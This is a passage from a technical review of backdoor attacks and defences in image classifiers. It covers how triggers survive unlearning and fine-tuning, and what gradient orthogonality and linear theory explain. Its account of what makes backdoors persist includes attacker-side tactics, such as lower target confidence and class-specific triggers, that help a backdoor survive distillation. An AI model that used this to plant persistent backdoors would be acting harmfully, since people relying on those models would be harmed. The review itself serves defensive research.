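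Xie and colleagues ran the procedure on ResNet-18 networks with twelve different backdoors. With a learning rate of about 0.0001, clean accuracy fell by around 50 percentage points from an average of about 93%, while the attack success rate hardly changed. They saw the same pattern with the Blend trigger on traffic signs, on ImageNet and in a VGG-16 network.

The number of clean images made little difference. With anywhere from one to 2,000 images, there was a learning rate that lowered clean accuracy at least somewhat more than attack success rate, typically one that brought clean accuracy down to about 40%.

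These networks are damaged, but they still classify far better than chance. Their remaining accuracy helps with the problem of collapse because it limits how many untriggered images can be receiving the target label. Suppose CA is 44%. Only 10% of test images belong to the target class, so at least 34% of all test images must come from other classes and be correctly labelled. That is 38% of the images outside the target class, which leaves at most 62% that could receive the target label without the trigger. About 97% receive it with the trigger, so the trigger must still add roughly 35 points or more.

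The true effect is probably much larger. The shifted labels map only one class in ten to the target, so the training doesn't push the network to assign every input to the target class. Clean unlearning, by contrast, rewards any confident wrong answer.

In five of the twelve attacks, including BadNets and Blend, the attacker poisoned only 150 training images, or 0.3% of the total. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning already worked poorly with 250 poisoned images. The comparison is loose because the two sets of networks were trained differently, but it suggests that a trigger can keep working after a network loses its normal accuracy, even when the trigger's neurons are hard to separate from clean ones.

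Results for a trigger that nobody planted are harder to reconcile with the usual explanation. A network trained only on clean data can still have a "natural" trigger, a pattern that makes it assign almost any image to one class. Xie and colleagues tested one on a clean CIFAR-10 network before and after the same wrong-label training. CA fell from 94.2% to 44.8%, but ASR only from 99.2% to 95.3%. On traffic signs, CA fell from 96.8% to 41.0% and ASR from 99.3% to 83.0%.

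No poisoned images had trained a special set of weights in these networks, so a trigger's effect can persist without one. A simpler possibility is that an effective trigger raises its class's score much further above the other classes than an ordinary image raises the correct class's score. The same change to the weights would then overturn the clean predictions first, wherever the weights behind the trigger were. Xie and colleagues did not measure these score gaps.

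### What the detector shows

Xie and colleagues built the expert in order to catch triggered images when the network is in use. An image is suspicious if the original network $M$ and the expert $B$ agree about it, because the expert should have forgotten how to classify clean images. They add a third network, $M'$, which they fine-tune on correct labels to weaken the backdoor. For an image $x$ that the original network assigns to class $\tilde y = M(x)$, the basic score is

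$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Conf}_{M'}(\tilde y \mid x)}{\mathrm{Conf}_{B}(\tilde y \mid x)}$$

where Conf is the probability that a network gives to that class. The detector rejects images with low scores: the expert agrees with the original prediction and the fine-tuned network doesn't. The experiments use a slightly adjusted version of this ratio.

On WaNet, an attack that subtly warps the whole image, the detector's AUROC was 99.7%. Across all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 it averaged 99.0%, with a low of 96.1%. An expert that had collapsed onto the target label could score almost as well, so these results don't prove that the expert still recognises the trigger.

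An expert that had collapsed to labelling every image an aeroplane, the target class, would agree with the original network on every successful triggered image. It would disagree on every clean image except the roughly one in ten that the original network also calls aeroplanes. Its AUROC would be about 95%, even though it couldn't detect the trigger. The fine-tuned network could then separate real aeroplanes from triggered images and push the combined score close to 100%. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collapsed expert alone would score above 99.9%, so the near-perfect results there don't rule out collapse either.

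For the Blend attack, Xie and colleagues report that the expert alone reached 96.76% and the fine-tuned network alone reached 96.35%, while the full detector exceeded 99%. The expert is therefore only slightly better than a collapsed one would be, and the fine-tuned network contributes about as much as the expert. With fewer than 1,000 clean images, the fine-tuned network dropped below 90%, while the expert stayed near 95%.

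The detector can work when the expert has lost the backdoor. At a learning rate of 0.001, the expert's ASR and CA both fell to about zero, but the detector's AUROC was 99.9% for BadNets and 95.2% for Blend. A high detector AUROC is therefore poor evidence that the backdoor survived.

Xie and colleagues ran one comparison that can distinguish recognition from collapse. They replaced the fine-tuned network with networks that other defences had tried to repair. Fine-pruning had failed on BadNets, leaving ASR at 100%. The fine-pruned network was more confident about triggered images than clean ones, so its AUROC alone was 10.1%, far worse than guessing. Combined with the expert, it reached 100.0%. A collapsed expert would have scored real aeroplanes and triggered images alike, and the fine-pruned network would then have ranked them in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of roughly 90%. The expert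 therefore distinguishes the trigger from the target class for BadNets.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every attack. For Dynamic, whose trigger varies between images, adding the expert to the fine-pruned network raised the AUROC from 8.3% to only 66.6%.

An all-to-all attack is a stricter test because it has no single target that an expert could predict for every input. The detector reached 95.5% on one such attack, but much of that could come from the fine-tuned network, and Xie and colleagues don't separate its contribution from the expert's.

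The expert also doesn't respond to every pattern that makes the original network predict the target label. Xie and colleagues searched for new patterns that work on the original network but not on the expert. For the BadNets network, these patterns had an average ASR of 73.5% and reduced the detector's AUROC to 87.0%. For the Blend network, they reduced the AUROC to 57.6%. Some of them may work through ordinary features of the target class, which the expert has partly lost.

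### Larger steps remove the backdoor too

The backdoor does not persist at higher learning rates. At 0.001, ten times the usual rate for ResNet-18, wrong-label training reduces both CA and ASR to about zero. Xie and colleagues conclude that the network unlearns the backdoor more slowly than its normal function, and cite a theorem about linear models as an intuitive justification. "More slowly" here means that the backdoor survives one pass through the data at a higher learning rate than the normal function does.

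An ASR of zero is ambiguous after training on shifted labels. A network that learned to shift every prediction by one class would classify triggered images as the class after the target, so its ASR would be zero even though it still detected the trigger perfectly.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, had already used wrong labels for the opposite purpose, to make a network forget its backdoor. One experiment started with a VGG-16 network that had a CA of 92% and an ASR of 99%. In each of ten separate runs, they retrained this network for one pass over 1,000 clean images, giving random wrong labels to 100 images in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. CA and ASR both fell to almost zero as the share of wrong labels grew, and ASR fell slightly faster.

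Xie and colleagues think a higher learning rate may explain the difference. That would explain why clean accuracy and attack success both fell, but not why attack success fell first. Random labels are an unlikely cause, because Xie and colleagues found that backdoors persisted with those too. VGG-16 is also unlikely to be the full explanation, since they saw clean accuracy fail first in that architecture with the Blend trigger. The trigger could matter, as Zhu and colleagues used a polygon. Zhu and colleagues' example covers only one network and one trigger, so it can't establish a general rule, but it shows that clean accuracy doesn't always fail first.

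Their full defence retrains the network on correct labels after the forgetting step, which helps clarify what a zero ASR means. If forgetting had only rearranged the output labels, relearning the correct ones would probably have made the trigger work again. Instead, ASR stayed between 1.17% and 3.67% in eight CIFAR-10 networks, while accuracy returned to within about two points of its original value.

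Half of these networks had a backdoor called TrojanNet, in which the attacker trains a small separate network to recognise the trigger and joins it to the main one just before the final layer. Although the trigger detector has its own weights, forgetting on 50 images and then retraining on 5,000 cut ASR from 100% to 3.17% in ResNet-18. Separate weights evidently don't guarantee that the backdoor survives, because the signal still has to pass through an output layer that clean images also use. Zhu and colleagues found in a VGG-16 network that the forgetting step changed the layers nearest the output most.

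The forgetting step was necessary for this result. Continued training on the same amount of correctly labeled data produced a gap between clean accuracy and attack success rate of only 40% of the original clean accuracy. If clean accuracy stayed near its original 96.5%, this gap means the trigger still worked more than half the time.

### Correct labels often reverse the order

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can remove a backdoor while leaving clean accuracy almost intact. Lin and colleagues tested it as a baseline, using 5% of the training data. The table shows the ASR before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They did not run SIG on Tiny ImageNet.

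| Attack | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | Tiny ImageNet before | Tiny ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.48% | 100.00% | 0.09% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 98.85% | 1.65% |
| SIG | 98.27% | 2.37% | – | – |
| Trojan | 100.00% | 5.99% | 99.98% | 0.50% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 99.49% | 0.19% |
| SSBA | 97.86% | 74.79% | 97.71% | 91.57% |
| LF | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.57% | 94.87% |
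| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.71% | 97.73% |

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy (CA) fell only from 91.32% to 89.96%. The same kind of backdoor outlasts normal accuracy under gentle wrong-label training, but here it disappears first. Its resilience therefore depends on the update as well as on the backdoor.

The BadNets result also counts against a strong version of step 4. If clean images produced no useful gradient for anything the trigger depends on, training on them could not have disabled the backdoor. Either the backdoor's own weights changed, or changes elsewhere in the network overrode their effect.

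The average ASR on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning was 34.75%, but five backdoors largely disappeared and three mostly survived. The same three survived on Tiny ImageNet. Trigger size can't explain the difference, because SIG, WaNet and Blended all alter the whole image, and fine-tuning removed the first two but not Blended.

One explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't move some networks far enough. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. Larger learning rates speed up removal. This guarantee doesn't apply to deep networks, whose training can settle at a point where both the clean loss and the backdoor loss are low.

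*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and backdoor losses during fine-tuning for four attacks. The networks often remained in what the paper calls a "backdoor region". A shortage of images could not be the cause, because fine-tuning used all the available clean data. Pushing the weights further from their starting point lowered the attack success rate (ASR) with little effect on the clean loss.

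Xie and colleagues' third network fits this account. They fine-tuned it on correct labels with an initial learning rate of 0.1, high enough to drive its accuracy to about zero in the first pass or two before it recovered to around 80%. The network then separated Blend images from clean ones with the AUROC of 96.35% mentioned above, because it no longer gave the target label the same confidence. The Blended backdoor had almost entirely survived Lin and colleagues' milder fine-tuning, though their attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images instead of 0.3%.

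## Why clean features might be forgotten first: linear models and gradient overlap

Training on wrong labels often breaks normal accuracy before it breaks the trigger, while fine-tuning on correct labels often breaks the trigger first. A linear model shows how both can happen. In such a model, the trigger's survival depends on overlap, meaning how much clean and triggered inputs use the same weights and produce gradients for them. The number of weights behind the trigger matters only when clean inputs also use those weights.

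### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A model adds up its weighted inputs to get a score, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Four clean inputs are each +1 for an image of class +1 and −1 for an image of class −1. A fifth input is 0 in clean images and 1 when the trigger is present. The four clean weights are 1 each, the trigger weight is 6, and the target label is +1.

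A clean image's margin is its score multiplied by its true class. Every clean image here has a margin of 4, so the model classifies them all correctly. Adding the trigger to an image of class −1 raises its score from −4 to 2, so the model predicts the target label.

Now suppose gradient ascent on clean images lowers each clean weight by 1.5, to −0.5. The clean margin falls from 4 to −2, and the model misclassifies every clean image. The trigger input was 0 in all of those images, so its weight received no gradient and the trigger still adds 6 to the score.

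ASR would be misleading here, as with the two-label film reviews. But the trigger still moves the model's output for an image of class +1 from −2 to 4.

If the trigger is spread over four inputs with weights of 1.5 each, it still contributes 6 before and after gradient ascent. It now uses as many weights as the clean task, so concentration alone doesn't explain why it survives.

Gradient ascent on clean images also changes the trigger weights if those images have nonzero values on the trigger inputs. Suppose each trigger input is +0.1 in clean images of class +1 and −0.1 in clean images of class −1. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so ascent that lowers the clean weights by 1.5 lowers each trigger weight by 0.15.

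| Trigger weights | Leak per trigger input | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Four of 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| One of 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.85 |
| Four of 1.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.40 |
| Four of 1.5 | 0.025 | 6 | 5.85 |

The trigger loses 1.5 times the total leak. In the fourth row, a trigger spread over four weights loses more than one on a single weight only because its total leak is four times as large. In the last row, the total leak is the same as for the single weight, and the loss is the same too. Concentrating the trigger in fewer weights therefore helps only by reducing overlap.

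How much it helps depends on the optimiser. If Adam moved all the weights by the same amount, any class-signed leak, however small, would lower each trigger weight by the full 1.5. The single weight would drop from 6 to 4.5, while the four weights of 1.5 would drop to zero, removing the backdoor.

A leak can also strengthen the trigger. Suppose that the single trigger input is +0.1 in all clean images. The trigger weight then pushes every image slightly towards class +1, so the margin is 4.6 for images of class +1 and 3.4 for images of class −1. With the usual logistic loss, the class −1 images have more than three times the gradient (0.032 against 0.010), so they determine which way the trigger weight moves. Raising the weight increases their loss. In this small model, unlearning clean images by gradient ascent therefore raises the weight and strengthens the backdoor, while fine-tuning on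 clean images with correct labels lowers the weight and weakens it.

The example doesn't match measurements from real networks. Without a leak, the trigger weight in the example doesn't change at all, but in real networks the weights of backdoor neurons change a lot during clean unlearning.

### The confusion training theorem

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about a linear model that forgets clean images while it still fits poisoned ones. Xie and colleagues offer this theorem as an intuitive justification for their backdoor experts.

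The theorem concerns confusion training, a method for finding poisoned images in a training set. The defender has the suspicious training set and a small set of trusted clean images. After training a network on the suspicious set, the defender continues training on batches from that set mixed with trusted images that have wrong labels and a much larger weight in the loss. Clean images now come with contradictory labels, so the network can't fit them, but nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and the target label. The defender flags the images that the network still fits.

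Qi and colleagues' theorem assumes two classes and inputs with $d$ coordinates. Images of class −1 average $\mu$ on one group of $k$ coordinates, images of class +1 average $\mu$ on a second group of $k$, and every coordinate has random noise. The trigger adds $\mu$ to a third group of $k$ coordinates, and the target label is +1. Since all three groups are the same size, the result does not depend on the trigger being concentrated in fewer coordinates than the class features.

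The model minimises the exponential loss $\exp(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ by gradient descent with a small learning rate, and all the trusted images have flipped labels. With $n$ clean training images, a failure probability $\delta$ and a constant $C$, the main assumptions are

$$d \ge C\max\left(n^2\log\frac{n}{\delta},\; nk\mu^2\right), \qquad k\mu^2 \ge C\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

The first makes the model heavily overparameterised, with more weights than the square of the number of images, which is enough to fit the whole poisoned training set. The second makes the class signal stand out from the noise.

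Under these conditions there is some number of steps $T$ at which, with high probability, the detector catches all but a tiny share of the poisoned images and flags only a tiny share of the clean ones. The result covers only this well-chosen $T$, so it doesn't show that clean images are forgotten first at every stage of training.

The proof tracks how much each training example has added to the weights. A linear model trained by gradient descent ends up with its starting weights plus a sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient $\beta$ that grows while the model fits the example badly. Take a new clean image of class −1. The push it receives towards the wrong class is

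$$C_1 = k\mu^2\left(\sum_{\text{flipped}}\beta \;-\; \sum_{\text{correct}}\beta \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}}\beta\right)$$

where the first two sums cover images of class −1 with flipped and correct labels. The poisoned images add to the push because they too are pictures of class −1 with the label +1. Qi and colleagues expect the first two sums to cancel, since both sets of images come from the same distribution, and that leaves the poisoned images. A triggered image receives the same push $C_1$ towards +1, and a second one, $C_2$, from the trigger coordinates.

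So the gap between clean and triggered images comes from poisoned examples still in the training mixture. Clean unlearning and the wrong-label training of Xie and colleagues include no poisoned examples, so $C_2$ is zero and any remaining trigger response is left over from the original training.

The proof is also weak in how it bounds the error on triggered images. Qi and colleagues drop $C_2$ at that step and use only $C_1$, so they argue that triggered images receive the label +1 because clean images of class −1 do. The same bound would hold for a model that didn't respond to the trigger at all, which is another form of the collapse to the target label. Their setup does preserve the trigger's effect, as the worked example does, but the proof doesn't use that effect. The calculation also covers only clean images of class −1, so it doesn't show whether the model forgets clean images of the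 target class.

The assumptions are far from realistic for deep networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, far fewer than the square of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is 2.5 billion. A deep network also learns its own features, so the trigger may share coordinates with other features. Qi and colleagues say that their analysis gives no guarantee for deep networks in general.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned only 0.3% of the training images. After they removed the flagged images and retrained ResNet-18 on the rest, the average attack success rate was at most 3.7%. Deep networks can evidently keep fitting poisoned images while failing on clean ones, at least while the poisoned images continue to reinforce the trigger.

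The theorem's use of wrong labels instead of gradient ascent matters less. In a two-class linear model, both procedures move the weights in the same direction but at different speeds. With logistic loss and a margin of 4, an image with a flipped label produces a gradient about 55 times as large as the same image does under ascent. With more than two classes, the directions also differ.

### Gradients at right angles

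The linear picture carries over to deep networks if the weights change only a little. For a small change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$,

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The network is then linear in its weights, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$ takes the place of the input coordinates in the worked example. Researchers call this approach the neural tangent kernel.

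Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, used it to explain why backdoors persist. They treat training on poisoned data as two tasks in sequence, because networks learn the trigger within about ten passes and then slowly learn to classify clean images. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights at the end of the backdoor stage and $\theta_c$ those at the end of the clean stage. Orthogonality is the assumption that

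$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b) \perp (\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

for every triggered image $x_b$. In words, the whole movement of the weights during clean training is at right angles to the direction that would change the network's output on triggered images. Their first theorem is that this output then stays the same. It follows in one line from the approximation above, since the second term is zero. The assumption does all the work.

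A second result allows for some overlap. If $r_b$ is the average squared error on triggered images before clean training and $\tilde r_b$ the error afterwards, then

$$\tilde r_b \;\le\; 2r_b + \frac{2K}{n_b}\left\lVert \phi(X_c)^\top \phi(X_b)\right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of triggered images, $K$ depends only on the clean images, and the last factor adds up the squared dot products between every clean gradient and every triggered gradient. If that overlap is small, the backdoor survives clean training. Zhang and colleagues add that a large overlap means the backdoor weakens, but this doesn't follow from an upper bound, because the true error may be well below the bound.

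Both results concern ordinary training that ends by fitting the clean images, whereas gradient ascent has no such endpoint. The basic reasoning still applies to a single step of ascent. If the clean gradient is at right angles to the triggered one, a step in either direction along the clean gradient leaves the triggered output approximately unchanged. This approximation can break down over many steps, and it probably has for a network whose loss on clean images has reached 40.

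Zhang and colleagues tested their two-stage picture by training a ResNet-18 on BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 for ten passes and then on clean images alone for 100. ASR was still 100% afterward, with a clean accuracy of 91%. By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small clean set cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on the same dataset to 1.48%. Orthogonality alone can't explain both results unless the two networks differed greatly in overlap.

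### How orthogonal are real backdoors?

Zhang and colleagues measure orthogonality by averaging the gradient over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 triggered images, then computing the angle between the two averages across the whole network. After 100 passes on CIFAR-10, the angles ranged from 79° for BadNets to 43° for Composite, an attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects. The angle for the clean network was 42°.

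They count angles of about 70° as orthogonal, following earlier work on deep networks. This is generous, since two random directions among 11 million weights would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°. At 79°, a small step of ascent on clean images raises the loss on triggered images by 19% as much as a step of the same length aimed directly at the backdoor. At 70° the figure is 34%, and at 43° it is 73%. So on these measurements, clean ascent should damage every backdoor somewhat, though most of them much less than a direct attack would.

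An angle far from 90° between the clean and triggered gradients doesn't prove that clean images use the trigger's weights. A triggered photograph still contains the original photograph, so its gradient reflects both the photograph and the trigger. In the worked example, the trigger has its own weight, which clean images don't use. Yet the angle between the clean gradient and the gradient for triggered images of class −1 is 153°, because the two tasks push the four clean weights in opposite directions.

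If orthogonality protects backdoors from clean updates, orthogonal backdoors should be the hardest to remove with clean data. Zhang and colleagues predict the opposite, and their results partly support this prediction. The table compares the angle with the ASR after two defences on CIFAR-10. The first, by Zhu and colleagues, trains the network on random wrong labels and then on the correct ones. The second, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and trains the original to imitate it.

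| Attack | Angle | ASR after wrong labels and relearning | ASR after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 1.45% | 0.87% |
| Lira | 72.8° | 2.01% | 100.00% |
| Blend | 72.6° | 2.03% | 2.22% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.07% | 96.47% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 1.97% | 1.31% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 27.02% | 99.01% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 52.35% | 93.89% |

Across the 13 attacks with a measured angle, the rank correlation between angle and remaining ASR is −0.78 for the first defence and only −0.26 for the second. Even the stronger correlation depends partly on ASR differences of a point or two between backdoors that the defence had nearly eliminated. Lira and Blend have almost the same angle, but distillation removes one completely and leaves the other untouched.

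The apparent contradiction may come from the relearning step. Relearning on clean images restores the features those images use. If the backdoor shares those features, as Composite does by design, relearning can restore it along with normal accuracy. Relearning doesn't restore a backdoor that uses separate features, so it stays gone once the forgetting step has broken it. High orthogonality would then protect a backdoor during gentle clean updates but hinder its recovery after drastic ones. Nobody has tested this directly, and it doesn't explain how the forgetting step breaks an orthogonal backdoor.

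Zhu and colleagues' own theory of that step uses the same linear approximation. They prove that, for a fixed set of clean images, random labels are the best choice for forgetting an unknown backdoor. Within the approximation, though, training on clean images can move the weights only along clean gradients, whatever the labels. If the triggered gradients were at right angles to all of these, even the best labels would cause no forgetting of the backdoor. The near-zero ASRs that Zhu and colleagues report must come from overlap between the gradients, or from weight changes too large for the approximation to describe. Both are likely in the shared output layer, where their forgetting step changes the weights most.

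Attackers have some control over the overlap. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to give the target label with less confidence. When they lowered the confidence setting from 1.0 to 0.2, the angle for a patch trigger fell from 79° to 66°, while ASR stayed at 100%. Distillation then left an ASR of 17.81% instead of 1.81%. Making the trigger work on only one class of image lowered the angles to between 47° and 53°. In the hardest of these cases, a patch that made the network label class 3 images as class 6, distillation left an ASR of 43%.

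The share of poisoned images hardly affected the angle. For the patch trigger, the angle was 78° with 1% of the training images poisoned and 80° with 50%. Yet removing the backdoor with Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced clean accuracy far more at 1% than at 10%. The angle therefore doesn't explain why a lightly poisoned backdoor is harder to remove.

The second property is the backdoor's linearity. Zhang and colleagues pick out the neurons that respond most to triggered images, add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, and measure how well a straight-line relationship predicts the change in its outputs. A perfect fit scores 1. BadNets scored 0.99, SIG 0.77 and Composite 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a clean network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to strong triggers, which drive ReLU neurons far above zero, where they behave linearly.

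High linearity makes simple models of backdoors more believable, but it adds little to the case that backdoors persist. Zhang and colleagues argue that a linear backdoor survives clean training because its sub-network doesn't overlap or conflict with the rest of the network, but that separation is what needs to be shown. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still lists linearity and this separation among the main accounts of how backdoors work.

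### Why triggers tend to be nearly orthogonal

Newer theory gives reasons to expect little overlap, at least at the level of pixels. The clearest case is a trigger in a direction that ordinary images never use, such as a corner pixel that is always dark in handwritten digits. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that an optimal linear model trained on such a trigger splits into one part along the trigger direction and another that handles clean images. On clean images, the model behaves exactly as if it had not been poisoned. A single poisoned example is enough to create the part along the trigger direction.

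Peinemann and colleagues study how backdoors are inserted, but their work has a direct consequence for unlearning. The clean loss has no gradient along a direction that the clean data doesn't use, so gradient ascent on clean images cannot change the malicious part. Only a penalty on the size of the weights could, because it acts on every weight regardless of the data.

Most pictures have no unused pixel, so the attacker must choose a direction that clean images use very little. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is enough. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical cosine between a random direction and an image is about 0.02, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is perfect alignment. But small overlaps add up over many images. In the linear attack of Peinemann and colleagues, the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean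 examples, because in the worst case they all work against the trigger. Small overlaps could add up in the same way during clean unlearning.

Orthogonality at the input also fades inside a network. Peinemann and colleagues bound how angles change from one ReLU layer to the next. For a very wide layer with random weights, the main term is

$$\cos\alpha' = \cos\alpha + \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\alpha - \alpha\cos\alpha\right)$$

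where $\alpha$ is the angle between two inputs and $\alpha'$ the angle between the layer's outputs. Two inputs at 90° come out at about 71°. After a second layer they are at 60°, and after a third at 53°. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they all point into the same corner of the space. Training can separate them again, but a trigger that is orthogonal to every clean image in the pixels is not automatically so in the deeper layers.

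Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They model two classes as Gaussian clouds centred on $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\mathbf C$. A classifier with weights $\theta$ is trained on data in which a fraction of the images carry a trigger of strength $\alpha$ along a direction $v$. They assume that $v^\top \mathbf C^j\mu$ goes to zero for every $j = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so the trigger has almost no correlation with what distinguishes the classes. They think this is plausible because random directions in high dimensions nearly always satisfy it and attackers don't design patches to resemble a class.

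One result is that a stronger trigger during training can produce a weaker backdoor. For squared loss, the classifier's alignment with the trigger has the form

$$v^\top\theta \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + D\alpha^2}$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $D$. It rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that a small weight is enough. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in the ASR of ResNet-18 networks trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2×2-pixel patch in the corner and a fixed trigger strength at test time. How easily a network learns a trigger is therefore a bad guide to how much weight it puts behind it.

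They also prove, for squared loss, that the most effective trigger lies in the direction along which clean images vary least. The same model makes this direction interesting for unlearning, although Flynn and colleagues deal only with training. Write $z = yx$ for a clean image multiplied by its class. Suppose that the trigger direction is at right angles to $\mu$ and is one of the covariance's own axes, with variance $s_v^2$. For Gaussian data, the gradient of the clean loss along the trigger direction is then

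$$v^\top\nabla L = s_v^2\,(v^\top\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell''(\theta^\top z)\right]$$

The last factor is positive for any strictly convex loss, so descent on clean images shrinks the trigger's weight and ascent enlarges it. This happens because a weight on something unrelated to the class adds noise to the clean scores, which raises the average loss. The worked example with a leak of +0.1 in both classes shows the same effect.

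The formula explains, without relying on concentration, why clean fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor that clean unlearning leaves intact or strengthens. It also predicts that both effects are weak for triggers in low-variance directions and absent for triggers in unused directions. Real networks don't satisfy the formula's linear and Gaussian assumptions, so these predictions need testing. One test would be to measure how much clean images vary along the trigger's direction inside the network and check whether that predicts which backdoors survive fine-tuning.

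### How fast gradient ascent removes a feature

The usual explanation starts with the claim that a trigger is simpler than a clean feature. If gradient ascent removed simple features more slowly than complex ones, simplicity alone could explain why the trigger survives unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) derive the exact dynamics of gradient ascent for a small network with one simple feature and one harder one. Their model has no trigger, and they study the removal of training data.

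The simple feature is a "shortcut", a single number equal to $c$ times the label in every example. The harder one is an XOR feature, which depends on whether two numbers have the same sign, so the network has to combine them. The XOR feature matches the label in most of the data but is reversed in a small share $\varepsilon$ of examples, which the network later has to forget. The features are scaled so that the two groups of examples cancel out and a network trained on all the data relies on the shortcut alone. A network retrained without the small group relies mainly on the XOR feature.

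Gradient ascent on the small group lowers the weight on the shortcut and builds up the XOR feature at the same time. It slowly reaches the same balance between the two as retraining does. If the network starts with a small enough weight on the XOR feature, or the shortcut is strong enough, ascent takes almost as long as retraining.

The delay comes from the network's confidence. Under continuous training with logistic loss, the time needed to raise the shortcut's weight from 0 to $A$ is

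$$\tau(A) = \frac{A}{c} + \frac{e^{cA}-1}{c^2}$$

As long as the XOR feature is negligible, ascent follows this path in reverse. With $c = 1$ and $A = 10$, the full path takes about 22,000 units of time. Lowering the weight from 10 to 9 takes 63% of that time, and lowering it from 5 to 0 takes less than 1%.

Training on the small group with random labels has a different result from ascent. The shortcut's strength relative to the XOR feature settles at $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is 9.5 if the group makes up 5% of the data. The shortcut stays dominant even if the network also keeps training on the remaining data. Random labels only push the network towards indecision on the small group, which it can reach when the two features cancel each other out, while ascent keeps pushing it past that point.

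The original network never learned the XOR feature, so these results don't show that ascent generally removes simple features more slowly. The simple feature was the only one that ascent weakened, and it was vulnerable because it appeared in every example that ascent used. A trigger could survive clean unlearning because it is absent from clean images, rather than because it is simple.

The closer parallel is poison unlearning, where every image contains the trigger. Networks fit triggered images early and to almost zero loss, so by the same arithmetic, gradient ascent on those images would probably leave the attack success rate unchanged for many steps before it suddenly fell.

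## Which neurons change most: the neuron weight change measurements

In the linear worked example, gradient ascent on clean images doesn't change the trigger's weight if clean images never use it. In deep networks, Lin and colleagues found that the neurons whose weights change most during clean unlearning tend to be the ones whose weights change most during poison unlearning. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues that backdoor neurons hardly change. The measurements are good evidence that clean unlearning alters weights the backdoor uses. They are weaker evidence that these neurons are specific to the backdoor, because neurons with a strong influence on the class scores probably change a lot whatever the network is unlearning.

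### Two unlearning runs from the same network

Lin and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the training images and made aeroplanes (class 0) the target class. They show the correlation for four attacks: BadNets, which always uses the same patch, and Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers vary from image to image.

They ran two separate gradient ascents from each backdoored network. Clean unlearning used 2,500 clean images and a learning rate of 0.0001, and stopped when clean accuracy (CA) fell to 10%. Poison unlearning used triggered images with the target label, and stopped when the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 10%. After each run, they calculated each neuron's neuron weight change (NWC), the sum of the absolute changes in its weights.

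The published plots cover the last convolutional layer, where each neuron is a filter with 4,608 weights. In one backdoored network, the highest score is about 3, so even the neuron that changes most changes by an average of less than 0.001 per weight. Together, these small changes are enough to bring accuracy down to chance.

In all four networks, neurons with high scores in one run tend to have high scores in the other. Lin and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they report no coefficient in the text and no error bars.

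Lin and colleagues' slides on the work summarise clean unlearning as lowering CA while ASR stays about the same, and poison unlearning as the reverse. If mostly the same neurons change most in both runs, the size of a neuron's weight change can't determine which behaviour the network loses, so the direction of the change must matter.

### Responses to the trigger rise and fall

To explain the correlation, Lin and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over clean images and over triggered images, before and after unlearning. Clean unlearning raised the activations on triggered images, and poison unlearning lowered them. Activations on clean images changed only slightly in either run.

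The neurons whose weights changed most during clean unlearning tended to have higher activations before unlearning, on both clean and triggered images. They are active on clean data, so step 3 of the usual argument (clean images rarely activate backdoor neurons) doesn't describe them well.

The proposed mechanism is that large responses to the trigger are easy to modify. Poison unlearning reduces them to break the backdoor, and clean unlearning increases them until they overwhelm the clean features. In support, Lin and colleagues report that the highest activation in a clean network, over both kinds of image, was 0.5676, compared with 1.7053 in a backdoored one. Neurons in the backdoored networks also had larger gradients during one pass of clean unlearning.

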